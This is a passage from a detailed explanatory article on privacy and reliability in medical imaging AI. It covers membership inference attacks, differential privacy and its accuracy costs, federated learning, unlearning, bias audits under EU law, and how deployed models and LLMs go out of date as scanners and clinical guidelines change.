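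Askari and Golnari then removed from the embeddings most of the information about age, sex and race that a linear classifier could use, and trained the heads again. The attack AUROC hardly changed. With RAD-DINO, it went from 0.694 to 0.695 for the linear head and from 0.907 to 0.913 for the larger one. The linear head's result is easier to interpret, although it comes from a single run, because that head had much less information about sex to use. A linear classifier's AUROC for sex fell from 0.998 to 0.683 on the altered RAD-DINO embeddings, but a neural network could still predict sex almost perfectly from them, so the larger head could still use that information. The small change in attack AUROC makes sense because the method removes only a few directions from an embedding of 512 or 768 numbers, and the head can still use the rest to fit individual patients.

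Removing the information narrowed the age gaps in diagnosis. With BiomedCLIP and the larger head, patients under 40 were underdiagnosed more often than the largest age group, by 16.7 percentage points before the removal and 5.4 after. With RAD-DINO, the gap fell from 13.6 to 10.1 points. This suggests that the heads had been using age. But with BiomedCLIP, the underdiagnosis rate for patients aged 80 and over went from 2.7 points below the largest group's to 3.5 points above it. The gap between Black and White patients also narrowed with BiomedCLIP, but not significantly. Diagnostic AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.02.

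A developer who removes demographic information to make a model fairer therefore shouldn't expect this to protect patients' privacy as well. This doesn't contradict Knolle and colleagues' finding that Medicaid patients and Black patients are over-represented among the most exposed. Askari and Golnari tested whether exposure depends on how clearly an embedding reveals a patient's group, after adjusting for the group's size and for unusual images. Knolle and colleagues didn't make those adjustments, and the patients they identified are exposed whatever the reason. In Askari and Golnari's data, the best predictors of exposure were having many findings, rare findings or an embedding unlike other patients', but most of the variation in exposure between patients remained unexplained.

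### Patients with many records

Patients often have several images in a dataset, and an attacker who detects that one of them was used for training knows that the patient's data was used. Knolle and colleagues therefore gave each patient the highest attack AUROC among their records. This makes patients with many records look more exposed, partly because each extra record is another chance for a high score.

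Scoring patients by their highest-scoring image can overstate the risk for those with many images. Suppose a model reveals nothing about who was in its training set, so the true attack AUROC is 0.50 for every record. With 100 models trained on a record and 100 trained without it, the standard error of the estimated AUROC is about 0.04. A patient with one image would score 0.50 on average, while the highest of 20 images would average about 0.58 if the errors were independent. Errors for images of the same patient are usually related, which makes the effect smaller, but it can still matter in the mammography dataset, where the average patient had about 19 images.

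On CheXpert, Askari and Golnari found that the number of images per patient accounted for 19–33% of the variation in exposure between patients when they scored each patient by their most exposed image. When they used the average across a patient's images or one image chosen at random, it accounted for 4% or less, except with RAD-DINO's linear head, where it accounted for 11–14%. When they assigned membership at random, 1% of patients still had an attack AUROC above about 0.61. An AUROC of 0.6 for a single patient is therefore weak evidence, but chance can't explain the scores above 0.9.

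The highest score across a patient's images is the right measure of risk if the attacker might have the patient's whole file and can work out which image is most revealing. If the attacker has only one stolen X-ray, the score of a randomly chosen image gives a better estimate.

### The encoder's own training data

All these results for heads concern membership in the head's labelled training set. The encoder's pretraining set is separate and usually much larger. RAD-DINO's pretraining data included CheXpert, so Askari and Golnari's test patients may have been in the encoder's training data whether or not they were in the head's. Their attack compares heads on the same encoder, so it can't detect membership in the pretraining set. Membership in the head's training set may be more sensitive, because a hospital might train a head only on patients with one disease.

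An encoder produces no diagnosis, so attacking it requires a different signal. *EncoderMI* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2021) introduced the first membership inference attack on encoders with contrastive pretraining and tested it on models including OpenAI's CLIP. The attacker makes several altered versions of an image, for example by cropping it, and compares their embeddings. These tend to be more similar if the encoder was pretrained on the image, as *Dataset Inference for Self-Supervised Models* (2022) explains. Stopping the pretraining earlier weakens the attack but also makes the encoder less useful.

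The closest medical test used ECGs instead of images. Wang, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders*, pretrained four kinds of encoder on each of five datasets. One attack measured how close a person's average embedding was to those of known members. For the two contrastive encoders, it identified every member in two small datasets, with an attack AUROC of 1.00. In the largest dataset, the AUROC was 0.68–0.69 for these encoders and 0.52–0.58 for masked autoencoders. Masked autoencoders can also reveal membership because they may fill in hidden parts of a record more accurately if they were trained on it. In one small dataset, an attack using this difference had an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.75 for the attack using embeddings.

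The perfect scores are much less alarming than they look, because all the non-members came from other datasets. In one of the two small datasets, a single-lead recorder took 1,000 measurements a second, compared with 128 to 360 in the other datasets. An encoder that merely preserved traces of that recorder would let the attacker separate the groups perfectly. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that identifying someone's cohort is a privacy risk in itself. It can be, since the other small dataset consisted of heart failure patients, and placing someone in it would reveal their diagnosis. But the attack might also flag a patient of the same clinic whose data was not used in training.

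A comparison within one dataset avoids this problem. In 2025, Tonekaboni and colleagues compared 10,000 records from the training and test patients of EHRMamba2, the health-record model. The training patients scored slightly higher, but the difference was not significant. Stibbe and colleagues' test with random labels likewise found only slight memorization on average. Neither result rules out that a few patients are highly exposed. Looking for such patients with Knolle and colleagues' method would require pretraining a foundation model 200 times, which is probably too expensive for anyone.

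### What the attacker must already have

According to TUM, an attacker needs access to the model, the target's record, and computers running similar models. Attacks on classifiers also use the correct diagnosis, because they measure the model's confidence in it. The software has to display that confidence, or something close to it, so a product that only flags a scan gives the attacker less information.

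An attacker may not need the complete record. Knolle and colleagues repeated their attack with only a patient's age, sex, main complaint and vital signs from the emergency department records, and with one of the 12 leads of an ECG. The attack became weaker overall, but some patients remained highly exposed. They did not run this test on images.

Even a successful attack is a poor way to search a large population. Suppose an insurer has X-rays of 100,000 applicants, and 100 of those X-rays were used to train a head that leaks as much membership information as RAD-DINO's larger one. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the insurer would flag about 12 members and wrongly flag about 100 other people, so only 11% of the flags would be right. The attack is far more dangerous if it targets someone the attacker already suspects. If the attacker starts with a 50% estimate that Maria was in the training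 set, a positive result raises it to 99%.

### When the patient comes back

An attacker can sometimes detect that a patient was in the training set from a later record instead of the original. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, trained models on patients' earlier ECGs, chest X-rays or emergency department records and tested them on later ones. Including a patient's earlier emergency visits in training significantly changed a random forest's predictions for 94% of those visits and 2.25% of later ones. For a neural network, the figures were 3.6% and 0.1%. An attacker with only a later record will therefore usually fail, but training on a patient's earlier ECGs still changed some predictions for ECGs recorded more than 25 years after the last one used in training.

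Training on a patient's records can harm that patient even if nobody attacks the model. In simulations, models trained on a patient's earlier records were more likely to miss a condition the patient had since developed. For example, a model that had learned from several normal ECGs of one person might underestimate the probability of that person's first heart attack. The number of extra missed diagnoses was modest, and the researchers had chosen test records that included more new conditions than usual. They studied models trained for diagnosis, so the size of the effect in foundation models is unknown.

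The same models were more accurate for returning patients whose health had not changed than for new patients. A hospital that tests a model on returning patients could therefore overestimate its accuracy, because most of them come back with the same conditions. The hospital could leave those patients out of the test, but de-identification makes it hard to identify them.

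## Privacy protections and what they cost

Differential privacy limits how much any attacker can learn from one record, whatever else they know. Developers achieve it by adding noise during training, which usually makes the model less accurate. Other protections, such as keeping scans inside the hospital, can reduce accuracy less, but each stops only some attacks.

### The guarantee

Suppose a developer could train on a set of records $D$ that includes Maria's X-ray, or on a set $D'$ that is identical except that it lacks her X-ray. Training is partly random, so either set could produce many different models. A training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair of sets and every group $S$ of possible models,

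$$P[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

and the same holds with $D$ and $D'$ swapped. In words, adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, apart from a small allowance $\delta$.

Researchers call $\varepsilon$ the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stricter protection. In the earlier example, an attacker who thought it 50% likely that Maria was in the training set became 99% sure after a positive result. If $\delta$ is zero, an attack on a model trained with $\varepsilon = 1$ can't raise the attacker's estimate from 50% to more than 73%, because it can multiply the odds by at most 2.72. With $\varepsilon = 8$ the limit is 99.97%, so the formal guarantee is weak, though the noise may still defeat known attacks.

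The allowance $\delta$ has to be very small, because a procedure that published one randomly chosen record out of $n$ in full would satisfy the definition with $\delta = 1/n$.

The guarantee covers only what Maria's own record adds to the model. If a model learns from thousands of other patients that a certain shadow usually means cancer, an insurer with an X-ray of Maria showing that shadow can use the model to infer that she probably has cancer, whether or not her X-ray was in the training set.

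### Clipping, noise and accounting

The usual method is a modified form of ordinary training called DP-SGD. At each step, the software picks a random batch of $B$ records and computes a gradient $g_i$ for each one, which gives the direction and strength of the change that record would make to the model's weights $\theta$. It then shortens every gradient longer than a limit $C$, adds up the results, adds random noise and updates the weights:

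$$\tilde{g}_i = g_i \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\eta}{B}\left(\sum_i \tilde{g}_i + \sigma C\, \xi\right)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise, and $\xi$ is a list of independent random numbers from a standard normal distribution, one for each weight.

Suppose $C = 1$, a typical X-ray has a gradient of length 0.5, and an unusual one has a gradient of length 10. Without clipping, the unusual X-ray affects the weight update 20 times as much as the typical one. Clipping reduces this to twice as much, and the noise makes it difficult to tell whether the unusual X-ray was in the training data.

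Each training step uses some of the privacy budget, and software called a privacy accountant tracks the total. Adding up the losses from each step overstates the total loss. In *Differential privacy for medical deep learning*, a review of 74 studies, Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2026) explain that with better accounting the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so training four times as long about doubles $\varepsilon$. Using the finished model doesn't add to the privacy loss, however many questions people ask it, but training it further on the same patients' data does.

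### Protecting a record or a patient

Most software applies the differential privacy guarantee to single records. If a patient has $k$ records, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ can apply once for each, which weakens the limit for the patient to $e^{k\varepsilon}$. With $\delta = 0$, the highest possible attack AUROC for one record is $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$, or 0.73 at $\varepsilon = 1$. At the same $\varepsilon$, this maximum rises to 0.95 for a patient with three records and to practically 1 for a patient with 19 mammograms.

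Knolle and colleagues tested record-level protection on ECGs and mammograms. Attack AUROCs for individual patients fell as $\varepsilon$ fell. The researchers used the noise they had added to calculate an upper limit on the attack AUROC for a single record. In most settings, no patient's AUROC exceeded this limit, even though many patients had several records. At $\varepsilon = 1$, some patients' AUROCs exceeded it.

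This is consistent with the guarantee, which never covered whole patients. Some of the excess may also be due to chance, because Knolle and colleagues scored each patient by their most exposed record. They conclude that complete protection against membership inference requires a guarantee for each patient. The software would have to sample and clip all of a patient's images together, so that someone with 19 mammograms would influence training no more than someone with one. It can't do this if the dataset doesn't record which images belong to the same person.

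### What the noise costs

In *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging* (2024), Ziller, Mueller and colleagues measured how much privacy protections reduce accuracy on three datasets of very different sizes. For the classification tasks, the table gives Matthews' correlation coefficient, which is 0 for random guessing and 100 for perfect answers. For the liver scans, it gives the overlap between the model's outline and the correct one, also out of 100.

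| Task | Images | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | ε of a billion or more | No protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying CT, MRI and ultrasound | 1.3 million | 65.0 | 68.8 | 70.8 | 71.8 |
| Finding skin lesions that need immediate treatment | 10,015 | 15.6 | 37.5 | 52.0 | 51.7 |
| Outlining the liver on CT | 131 | 42.8 | 74.7 | 91.2 | 91.6 |
| Outlining liver tumours on CT | 131 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 29.7 | 28.4 |

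Models trained on small datasets lose the most performance because each record enters a larger share of the batches, so the software has to add more noise to stay within the same privacy budget. The tumour model was useless at $\varepsilon = 8$.

A privacy budget of a billion provides no meaningful mathematical guarantee, but Ziller and colleagues found that even the small amount of noise it requires stopped an attack that otherwise reconstructed every training image. They therefore call it negligent to train medical models without any differential privacy. However, the attack was extreme. It assumed a malicious server that coordinates training among hospitals, can redesign the network and processes one image at a time. The preprint *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging* (2023) reports that, even without noise, the same attack recovered fewer than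 5% of the images in the largest dataset when the server used the normal batch size. Ziller and colleagues also warn that a future attack might succeed despite the noise.

They consider membership inference much less relevant in practice because the attacker must already have the record. That is a fair point about an attacker who wants the image itself, but someone like the former cancer patient in TUM's example would still need a small privacy budget.

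Other studies show the same pattern. Mohammadi and colleagues found that imaging models usually remained useful at privacy budgets near $\varepsilon = 10$ but often lost substantial accuracy near 1. In one chest X-ray study, AUROC fell from 0.897 to 0.874 at $\varepsilon = 7.9$ and to 0.840 at 0.5. The losses were larger in a study of skin images, where accuracy fell from 69% to 61% at $\varepsilon = 10$ and to 43% at 3.

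### Whether pretraining reduces the cost

A model that already recognises useful patterns has less to learn from the noisy updates. In *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026) trained the same conventional network from five sets of starting weights, using five chest X-ray collections totalling 591,884 images. The table gives averages over the five collections.

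| Starting weights | AUROC, no protection | AUROC, ε ≤ 1 | AUROC in the worst age or sex group, ε ≤ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.639 | 0.521 | 0.498 |
| Labelled everyday photographs | 0.846 | 0.668 | 0.613 |
| Unlabelled web images (DINOv3) | 0.857 | 0.732 | 0.663 |
| Labelled chest X-rays | 0.871 | 0.821 | 0.782 |
| The same X-rays, with differential privacy | 0.844 | 0.772 | 0.697 |

Pretraining on chest X-rays instead of everyday photographs cut the loss from 0.178 to 0.050. Part of this advantage comes from the study's design. The networks pretrained on X-rays had already learned to classify the five findings in the test and kept their classification heads, so they began as working classifiers. The study did not include a foundation model pretrained on X-rays without labels, which would not have that head start.

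The benefit may also depend on where the X-rays come from. The pretraining X-rays came from emergency patients in Boston. When Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues tested on a German intensive-care collection left out of the private training, the network pretrained on photographs did slightly better than the one pretrained on X-rays, with an AUROC of 0.674 compared with 0.662.

Pretraining on patients' X-rays also shifts part of the privacy risk to those patients. If a hospital trains a head on RAD-DINO with differential privacy, the guarantee covers the hospital's patients but not those whose X-rays Microsoft used to pretrain RAD-DINO. Ziller and colleagues avoided pretraining on medical images for this reason. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues instead pretrained with differential privacy ($\varepsilon = 7.93$). This lowered AUROC by about 0.05 in later private training, but their model still beat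 DINOv3 in 18 of 20 comparisons.

Training fewer weights also helps. The noise is equally strong for every trained weight, so its total magnitude grows with the square root of the number of weights trained. It is about 110 times greater when training the whole network, which has 49.5 million weights, than when training only the head, which has about 4,000. On two of the collections, training only the head beat training the whole network in 10 of 12 comparisons. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them, beat training the whole network in 11 of 12. With the X-ray weights and $\varepsilon \le 1$, LoRA roughly halved the accuracy lost to privacy.

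These results come from convolutional networks, whereas most current foundation models are transformers. *Differential privacy representation geometry for medical image analysis* (2026) notes that transformers train unstably with DP-SGD, so fine-tuning a whole foundation model privately could reduce performance more. All of Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues' privacy budgets also apply to single X-rays, and protecting all of a patient's X-rays together would probably reduce performance further.

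### Whether noise harms small groups more

There is a good theoretical reason to expect private training to work less well for small groups. Clipping limits the size of each X-ray's gradient to $C$, so if 10 of the 1,000 X-rays in a batch come from a small group, they can contribute at most $10C$ to the model's update, while the other 990 can contribute up to $990C$. The added noise is the same size for both, so it can obscure a pattern that matters only to the small group.

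The medical evidence on how private training affects different groups is thin and mixed. Only five studies in Mohammadi and colleagues' review examined this. In one, on speech disorders, private training harmed some age groups disproportionately. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues cite earlier work on a large chest X-ray collection in which private training mostly did not widen gaps by age or sex.

In the study's own experiments, the AUROC gap between age bands grew from 0.039 to 0.044 with the X-ray weights and from 0.050 to 0.062 with DINOv3. The gap shrank with random weights, but only because the model became almost useless for everyone. The curated image lists did not include race, so the study did not test for gaps between racial groups.

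Privacy protection, like accuracy, can be unequal across groups. The mathematical limit on leakage is the same for every record, but some records may leak much less than it allows. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection*, measured how much better than guessing an attack did on different groups of images. Private training narrowed the difference between the most and least exposed groups from 4.9 to 3.5 percentage points. The images were handwritten digits, so these figures are weak evidence of how large the gaps would be among patients.

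### Federated learning protects the location of the data

In federated learning, several hospitals train one model without pooling their scans. A server sends each hospital a copy of the model, the hospital trains it on its own scans, and the server combines the updated copies. Keeping the scans at each hospital reduces the harm from a breach at a central database and leaves the hospital in control of its records.

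Knolle and colleagues point out that a model trained with federated learning is just as open to their attack as one trained on pooled data, because the attack uses only the finished model's predictions.

The model updates that hospitals share during federated training can also leak patient data. *Defending against Reconstruction Attacks through Differentially Private Federated Learning* describes an attack that reconstructs a chest X-ray from such an update. When the hospital trained with differential privacy at $\varepsilon = 10$, the reconstructions showed nothing recognisable, and a classifier could not predict the patient's sex from them. Hospitals that don't trust the server have to add the privacy noise themselves before sending their updates.

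Encryption can hide the updates from the server, or even let a developer train a model on data that nobody can read. But *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models* explains that the model's predictions still reveal what it learned once someone uses it.

### Synthetic data, access limits and smaller heads

Publishing synthetic scans prevents re-identification only if the generator doesn't copy its training scans, and Dar and colleagues' generators did copy theirs. If a hospital trains the generator with differential privacy, anyone can train any number of models on its output without further privacy loss, but the images are worse. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a generator of heart MRI scans whose Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, rose from 15.4 to 26.8 at $\varepsilon = 10$ and 29.8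 at $\varepsilon = 1$.

Access limits help protect a finished model from outside attackers. A hospital can require accounts and log every use. It can also show users only whether the software flagged a scan, which hides the confidence score that membership inference depends on. Capping the number of uses helps less, because Knolle and colleagues' attack requires only one prediction for the target's record. None of these limits work once a developer has published the model's weights.

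Askari and Golnari found that smaller heads and shorter training also reduce membership inference, often with little loss of accuracy. Neither measure guarantees privacy or protects the patients in the encoder's pretraining data. They are still a sensible first step because heads take so little compute to train that a developer can train hundreds and check which patients remain exposed.

### Removing a patient after training

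A patient may withdraw consent after a developer has trained a model. The GDPR gives people a right to have their personal data erased in some circumstances, with exceptions that include some research and public health uses. Deleting a patient's scan from the hospital's files does not remove what the model learned from it.

The reliable way to remove a patient's influence from a model is to retrain it without that patient's data. This is easy for a head on a frozen encoder, where it may take minutes, but retraining the encoder itself takes a great deal of computation. A developer can reduce that computation by splitting the patients among several models and combining their outputs, so that only one model has to be retrained. Each model then learns from fewer patients, which can reduce accuracy.

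Approximate unlearning instead adjusts the existing weights to cancel the influence of the patient's data. The goal is a model that nobody could distinguish from one trained without that data. This is difficult to check, because an attack can fail on average and still succeed against the patient who asked to be removed.

Removing a patient's data from a model protects the patient only from attacks on the new version. It doesn't affect copies that others have already downloaded, and someone who kept the old version could compare the two to work out whose data was removed. The developer also has to find the patient's records, which de-identification makes harder. Differential privacy limits each record's influence from the start, but it doesn't by itself satisfy a legal duty to delete data.

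### Auditing bias while collecting less data

To measure a model's sensitivity separately in Black and White patients, a developer needs to know each patient's race and have enough patients in each group. Patients from small groups tend to be over-represented among those most exposed to membership inference. But the GDPR requires organisations to collect no more personal data than their purpose needs, and it prohibits the use of data on health or ethnic origin unless an exception applies.

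The EU's AI Act originally let developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to detect and correct bias if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and required them to delete the sensitive data afterwards. Amendments published in July 2026 widened the legal basis for this use, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The new Article 4a still allows it only in exceptional cases, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. In January, data protection authorities had listed this use among their main concerns about the proposed amendments and warned against weakening people's rights, Mondaq reports.

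Article 4a permits developers to use sensitive data, but this is little help where hospitals never recorded patients' race. In the US, HIPAA does not include race or sex among the identifiers that hospitals must remove, so MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert could keep both. Where race was not recorded, a developer could predict it from the images, but wrong predictions would put patients in the wrong groups and could hide a real gap between those groups.

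To audit a model's error rates by race, the developer needs to know race only for the test patients. The developer can store this data separately from the scans and publish only each group's error rates. Differential privacy can protect those rates too. Suppose a group of known size has 100 patients with a disease, and the model flags 80 of them. One patient can change that count by at most 1, so at $\varepsilon = 1$ the standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 patients, or 1.4 percentage points of sensitivity. The ordinary sampling error is about 4 points. With only 10 such patients, the noise rises to 14 points, but the sampling error is about 13 points, so the group would be too small for a reliable audit even without the noise.

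## How a deployed model goes out of date

An audit measures a model's error rates on the patients, scanners and diagnoses of one period. The software can then run unchanged for years while hospitals upgrade their scanners, new diseases arrive and medical societies revise their rules. The word "drift" is often used for four kinds of change that affect different parts of a product: changes in the images, the patients, the meaning of a diagnosis and the recommended action. Only the first two are distribution shifts. A revised definition or guideline can make a model wrong about an image that looks just like its training images.

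Most of the imaging evidence comes from conventional networks, but a foundation model's encoder, head and threshold face the same changes.

### Four changes and what each one breaks

A software upgrade to the mammography machines in a Scottish breast screening programme changed the images they produced. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* tested Mia, a commercial product, on 55,916 screening visits from 2016 to 2019. With the same threshold throughout, Mia would have recalled 8–13% of women for further tests each month before the upgrade and 24–39% afterwards. Mia had not changed, and the first human reader's recall rate stayed in roughly the same range.

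The threshold had become wrong, so the vendor set one of 0.27 for the old machine software and one of 0.43 for the new. With these thresholds, Mia would have recalled 13% of women and found 91% of the cancers detected at screening. A new threshold isn't always enough. *The impact of updated imaging software* reports that some breast ultrasound models continued to work after a software update, while others generalised poorly.

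The mix of hospital patients changed in March 2020, when people with COVID-19 began to arrive and many people with other illnesses stayed away. A head trained before then has no output for COVID-19, so it can only classify an X-ray showing the disease as another condition, such as pneumonia, or as normal. The encoder may still separate COVID-19 from other conditions, in which case replacing the head would be enough to update the model.

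The meaning of a label changed in 2021, when the World Health Organization (WHO) redefined glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. Pathologists used to diagnose it from dead tissue or abnormal small blood vessels under the microscope. Now certain genetic changes are enough, provided the tumour has no mutation in the IDH genes. In *Spatial heterogeneity in DNA methylation and chromosomal alterations*, the new rules reclassified one patient's grade III astrocytoma as a grade 4 glioblastoma. A model head trained before the change would still give the old diagnosis.

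The recommended action for some lung nodules changed in 2019. Lung-RADS, a US system for reporting lung cancer screening scans, assigns each nodule a category with advice on what to do next. *State of the Art*, a review of lung cancer staging, reports that version 1.1 moved nodules of 6–10 mm next to the boundary between two lobes into a benign category. Software that finds and measures such a nodule correctly but still follows the 2014 version may recommend an unnecessary early scan in its text output.

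Following outdated advice can also lead to missed cancers. The 2022 version of Lung-RADS added criteria for unusual cysts, and *RADS ALPHABET* notes that up to 22% of lung cancers missed at a first screening were associated with cystic spaces.

### Monitoring the arrival of COVID-19

*CheXstray* (Soin, 2022) reported that a monitoring system for chest X-ray models could track a model's performance without the true diagnoses, but tested it only on simulated changes in the data. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) studied a real change, using a classifier for 14 findings and 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a Canadian hospital system.

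They tracked the classifier's AUROC using labels that software extracted from radiologists' reports. They also built a monitor that needed no labels. It represented each X-ray by the classifier's 14 outputs and numbers from an autoencoder (a network that compresses and rebuilds images), then tested whether 500 recent X-rays differed from 500 older ones by more than chance would explain.

The average AUROC stayed almost flat through the first wave of COVID-19. The label-free monitor detected the start and end of the wave, but with a delay. None of the 14 labels stood for COVID-19, so the flat AUROC does not mean that the classifier recognised the disease. If an X-ray of a COVID-19 patient showed lung opacity, a high score for opacity counted as a success.

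Kore and colleagues then simulated smaller changes by replacing part of a sample of 4,000 X-rays with X-rays from one group of patients. A monitor that used only the classifier's outputs was nearly as sensitive as the combined monitor. The combined monitor raised an alarm when X-rays from patients aged 18–35 replaced 5% of the sample, but only at 30% for patients over 65 and 40% for men. With samples of 500, it raised no alarm even when X-rays from men replaced 50% of the sample. A small hospital could need months to collect 4,000 X-rays, and many patients might have received wrong results by then.

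Ordinary variation makes monitoring even harder. Inpatients often have repeated chest X-rays, and *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) points out that these differ widely in the patient's position, the equipment and the number of tubes in view.

### Late diagnoses and hidden groups

Hospitals could monitor a model's accuracy directly if they learned the true diagnoses in time. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) used 39 months of follow-up in British breast screening to identify cancers that mammograms had missed. Some diagnoses never reach the screening service, for example because a woman moves away.

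Kelly and colleagues also ran Google's mammography software at 12 London sites in 2023 and 2024, without letting it affect patients' care. They had set its thresholds on data from about 2016. AUROC was 0.98 in both periods, but the software would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers.

After about two weeks, the researchers used these recall rates to choose stricter thresholds, which lowered the software's rates to 6.7% and 10%. Recall rates are available quickly but are hard to interpret. A rise can come from more false alarms or from more cancer among the women screened, and a model could miss more cancers while its recall rate stayed the same.

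Averages can also hide a local problem. In the older data, the software recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer Hologic machine and 6.3% of those imaged on an older one. Only 4,692 of these 82,532 screens came from the newer machine, so the combined rate was about 6.6%, and anyone tracking only that rate would probably have missed the difference. Similarly, when Kore and colleagues varied the mix of hospital sites, scores averaged over all findings changed by less than 3%, while those for some individual findings changed more.

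Small patient groups are the hardest to monitor. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within 5 percentage points takes 150–200 screen-detected cancers per group. Their London study found 73 cancers in about two months. For a group that makes up a tenth of the women and has the same cancer rate, collecting 150 would take more than three years.

### Alarms without harm

A detected shift in embeddings does not always make a model worse, because the head that scores them ignores some differences. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) changed the embeddings of two chest X-ray networks only in ways that left every score the same. A monitor that compared embeddings raised an alarm in all six tests, while one that compared the head's scores raised none.

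The researchers then altered the X-rays in 30 ways, for example by blurring or rotating them. Across the two networks, the embedding monitor raised an alarm in 97% of the 60 tests and the score monitor in 52%. Calibration improved in 22 of the 60 tests, which means that many of the alarms were not signs of worse calibration.

No single signal was the best indicator of every kind of harm. The average change in the predicted probabilities was the best indicator of increases in the Brier score, the mean squared error of those probabilities, but a poor indicator of losses of AUROC. The embedding monitor also missed some harm. In two other networks, it did not detect a change when Badea and colleagues deliberately shifted the scores enough to worsen the Brier score. These were controlled alterations, so the percentages are not estimates of how often alarms would be false in a hospital.

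### Superseded medical advice

A model that recommends treatment can go out of date even if it still reads scans correctly. In 2025, the European Association of Urology removed its advice to consider the drug sacituzumab govitecan, after the drug's US approval for urothelial cancer was withdrawn. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) cites this case as an example of the danger, since a model trained on the 2024 guideline might still suggest the drug.

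The following tests used only text, even when the model could also accept images. They measure models' medical knowledge and use of new guidelines, not what the models would write about a scan.

In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) built a test from Cochrane reviews, which summarise the evidence on a medical question and are often updated. The conclusion had changed for 512 questions. For example, a 2011 review found too little evidence on whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children, but the 2019 version concluded that they may help. Eight models had to classify the evidence as supporting a claim, refuting it or being insufficient, and they gave the outdated answer 32–41% of the time.

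That is weak evidence of outdated knowledge, because random guessing among three answers would pick the outdated one 33% of the time. The models' explanations are better evidence, since they often cited old reviews.

For *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026), Guan, Jin and colleagues wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about guidelines that had changed. Each offered the current advice, the outdated advice, two other wrong answers and "I don't know". The table shows how often, in percent, four of the models tested chose each option. The remaining responses were invalid.

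| Model | Current advice | Outdated advice | Other wrong answers | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7 | 15.1 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4o | 45.0 | 7.6 | 1.7 | 36.7 |
| MedGemma-27B | 53.7 | 15.6 | 6.3 | 24.4 |
| MedGemma-4B | 60.1 | 25.0 | 14.8 | 0.05 |

GPT-5 chose the outdated advice about ten times as often as the average other wrong answer, and MedGemma-4B chose it about three times as often. Guessing alone can't explain this, though outdated advice may also look more plausible than the other wrong answers. GPT-4o repeated outdated advice least often, partly because it often declined to answer.

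Accuracy fell gradually as guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at a model's training cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer advice appears less often in the training text. Search tools did not reliably fix this, since one raised GPT-5's accuracy by 5.6 points and another lowered it by 3.2.

Newer models can also make mistakes with revised guidelines. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models by giving them an old recommendation together with evidence from the updated guideline. The strongest, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised 98% of 1,709 changes but fully included them in its advice only 78% of the time.

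Incomplete advice usually left something out rather than repeating the old recommendation. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, failed to include the whole change in 41.5% of its answers but kept outdated content in only 5.9%. Telling it to prioritize the new evidence reduced outdated content to 4.3% but hardly affected omissions. Omissions can still be dangerous. Two clinicians examined 300 of its answers and judged 144 incomplete, and 61 of those clinically wrong.

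An older test was closer to imaging but still used written radiology findings. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Reporting and Data Systems Categorization*, GPT-4 and Claude-2 did better with a 2018 system for liver scans than with the 2022 version of Lung-RADS. The difference may be due to the age of the rules or their difficulty.

### A perfect score on an old definition

Suppose a developer trained a model before 2021 to recognise glioblastoma on tissue slides, and it still matches its old reference labels perfectly. *Histological and molecular glioblastoma, IDH-wildtype* reclassified 209 brain tumours without an IDH mutation. Under the previous rules, 146 were glioblastomas and 63 were lower-grade astrocytomas. Under the 2021 rules, 45 of those 63 are also glioblastomas, and the model would miss them.

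The model would therefore find 146 of 191 glioblastomas, a sensitivity of 76%, while still scoring 100% on its old test. It would classify the other 45 tumours, which doctors now class as grade 4, as less aggressive.

Monitors that compare images, embeddings or scores would not detect this, because none of these has changed. Comparing the model's answers with pathologists' new diagnoses would expose the errors. But the model would still appear accurate if the developer then retested it on the old labels.

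Datasets can keep outdated labels for years. TCGA's 1,122 gliomas were originally diagnosed by tissue appearance alone, under the 2000 and 2007 WHO criteria, according to *Reclassification of TCGA Diffuse Glioma Profiles*. *Integrative bioinformatic and experimental analysis reveals prognostic and immunological roles* found that the public platform supplying these data had not yet adopted the 2021 criteria, so the study reclassified the tumours. For *Prognostic stratification of glioblastoma patients by unsupervised clustering of morphology patterns*, a neuropathologist did the same before the team analysed the slides.

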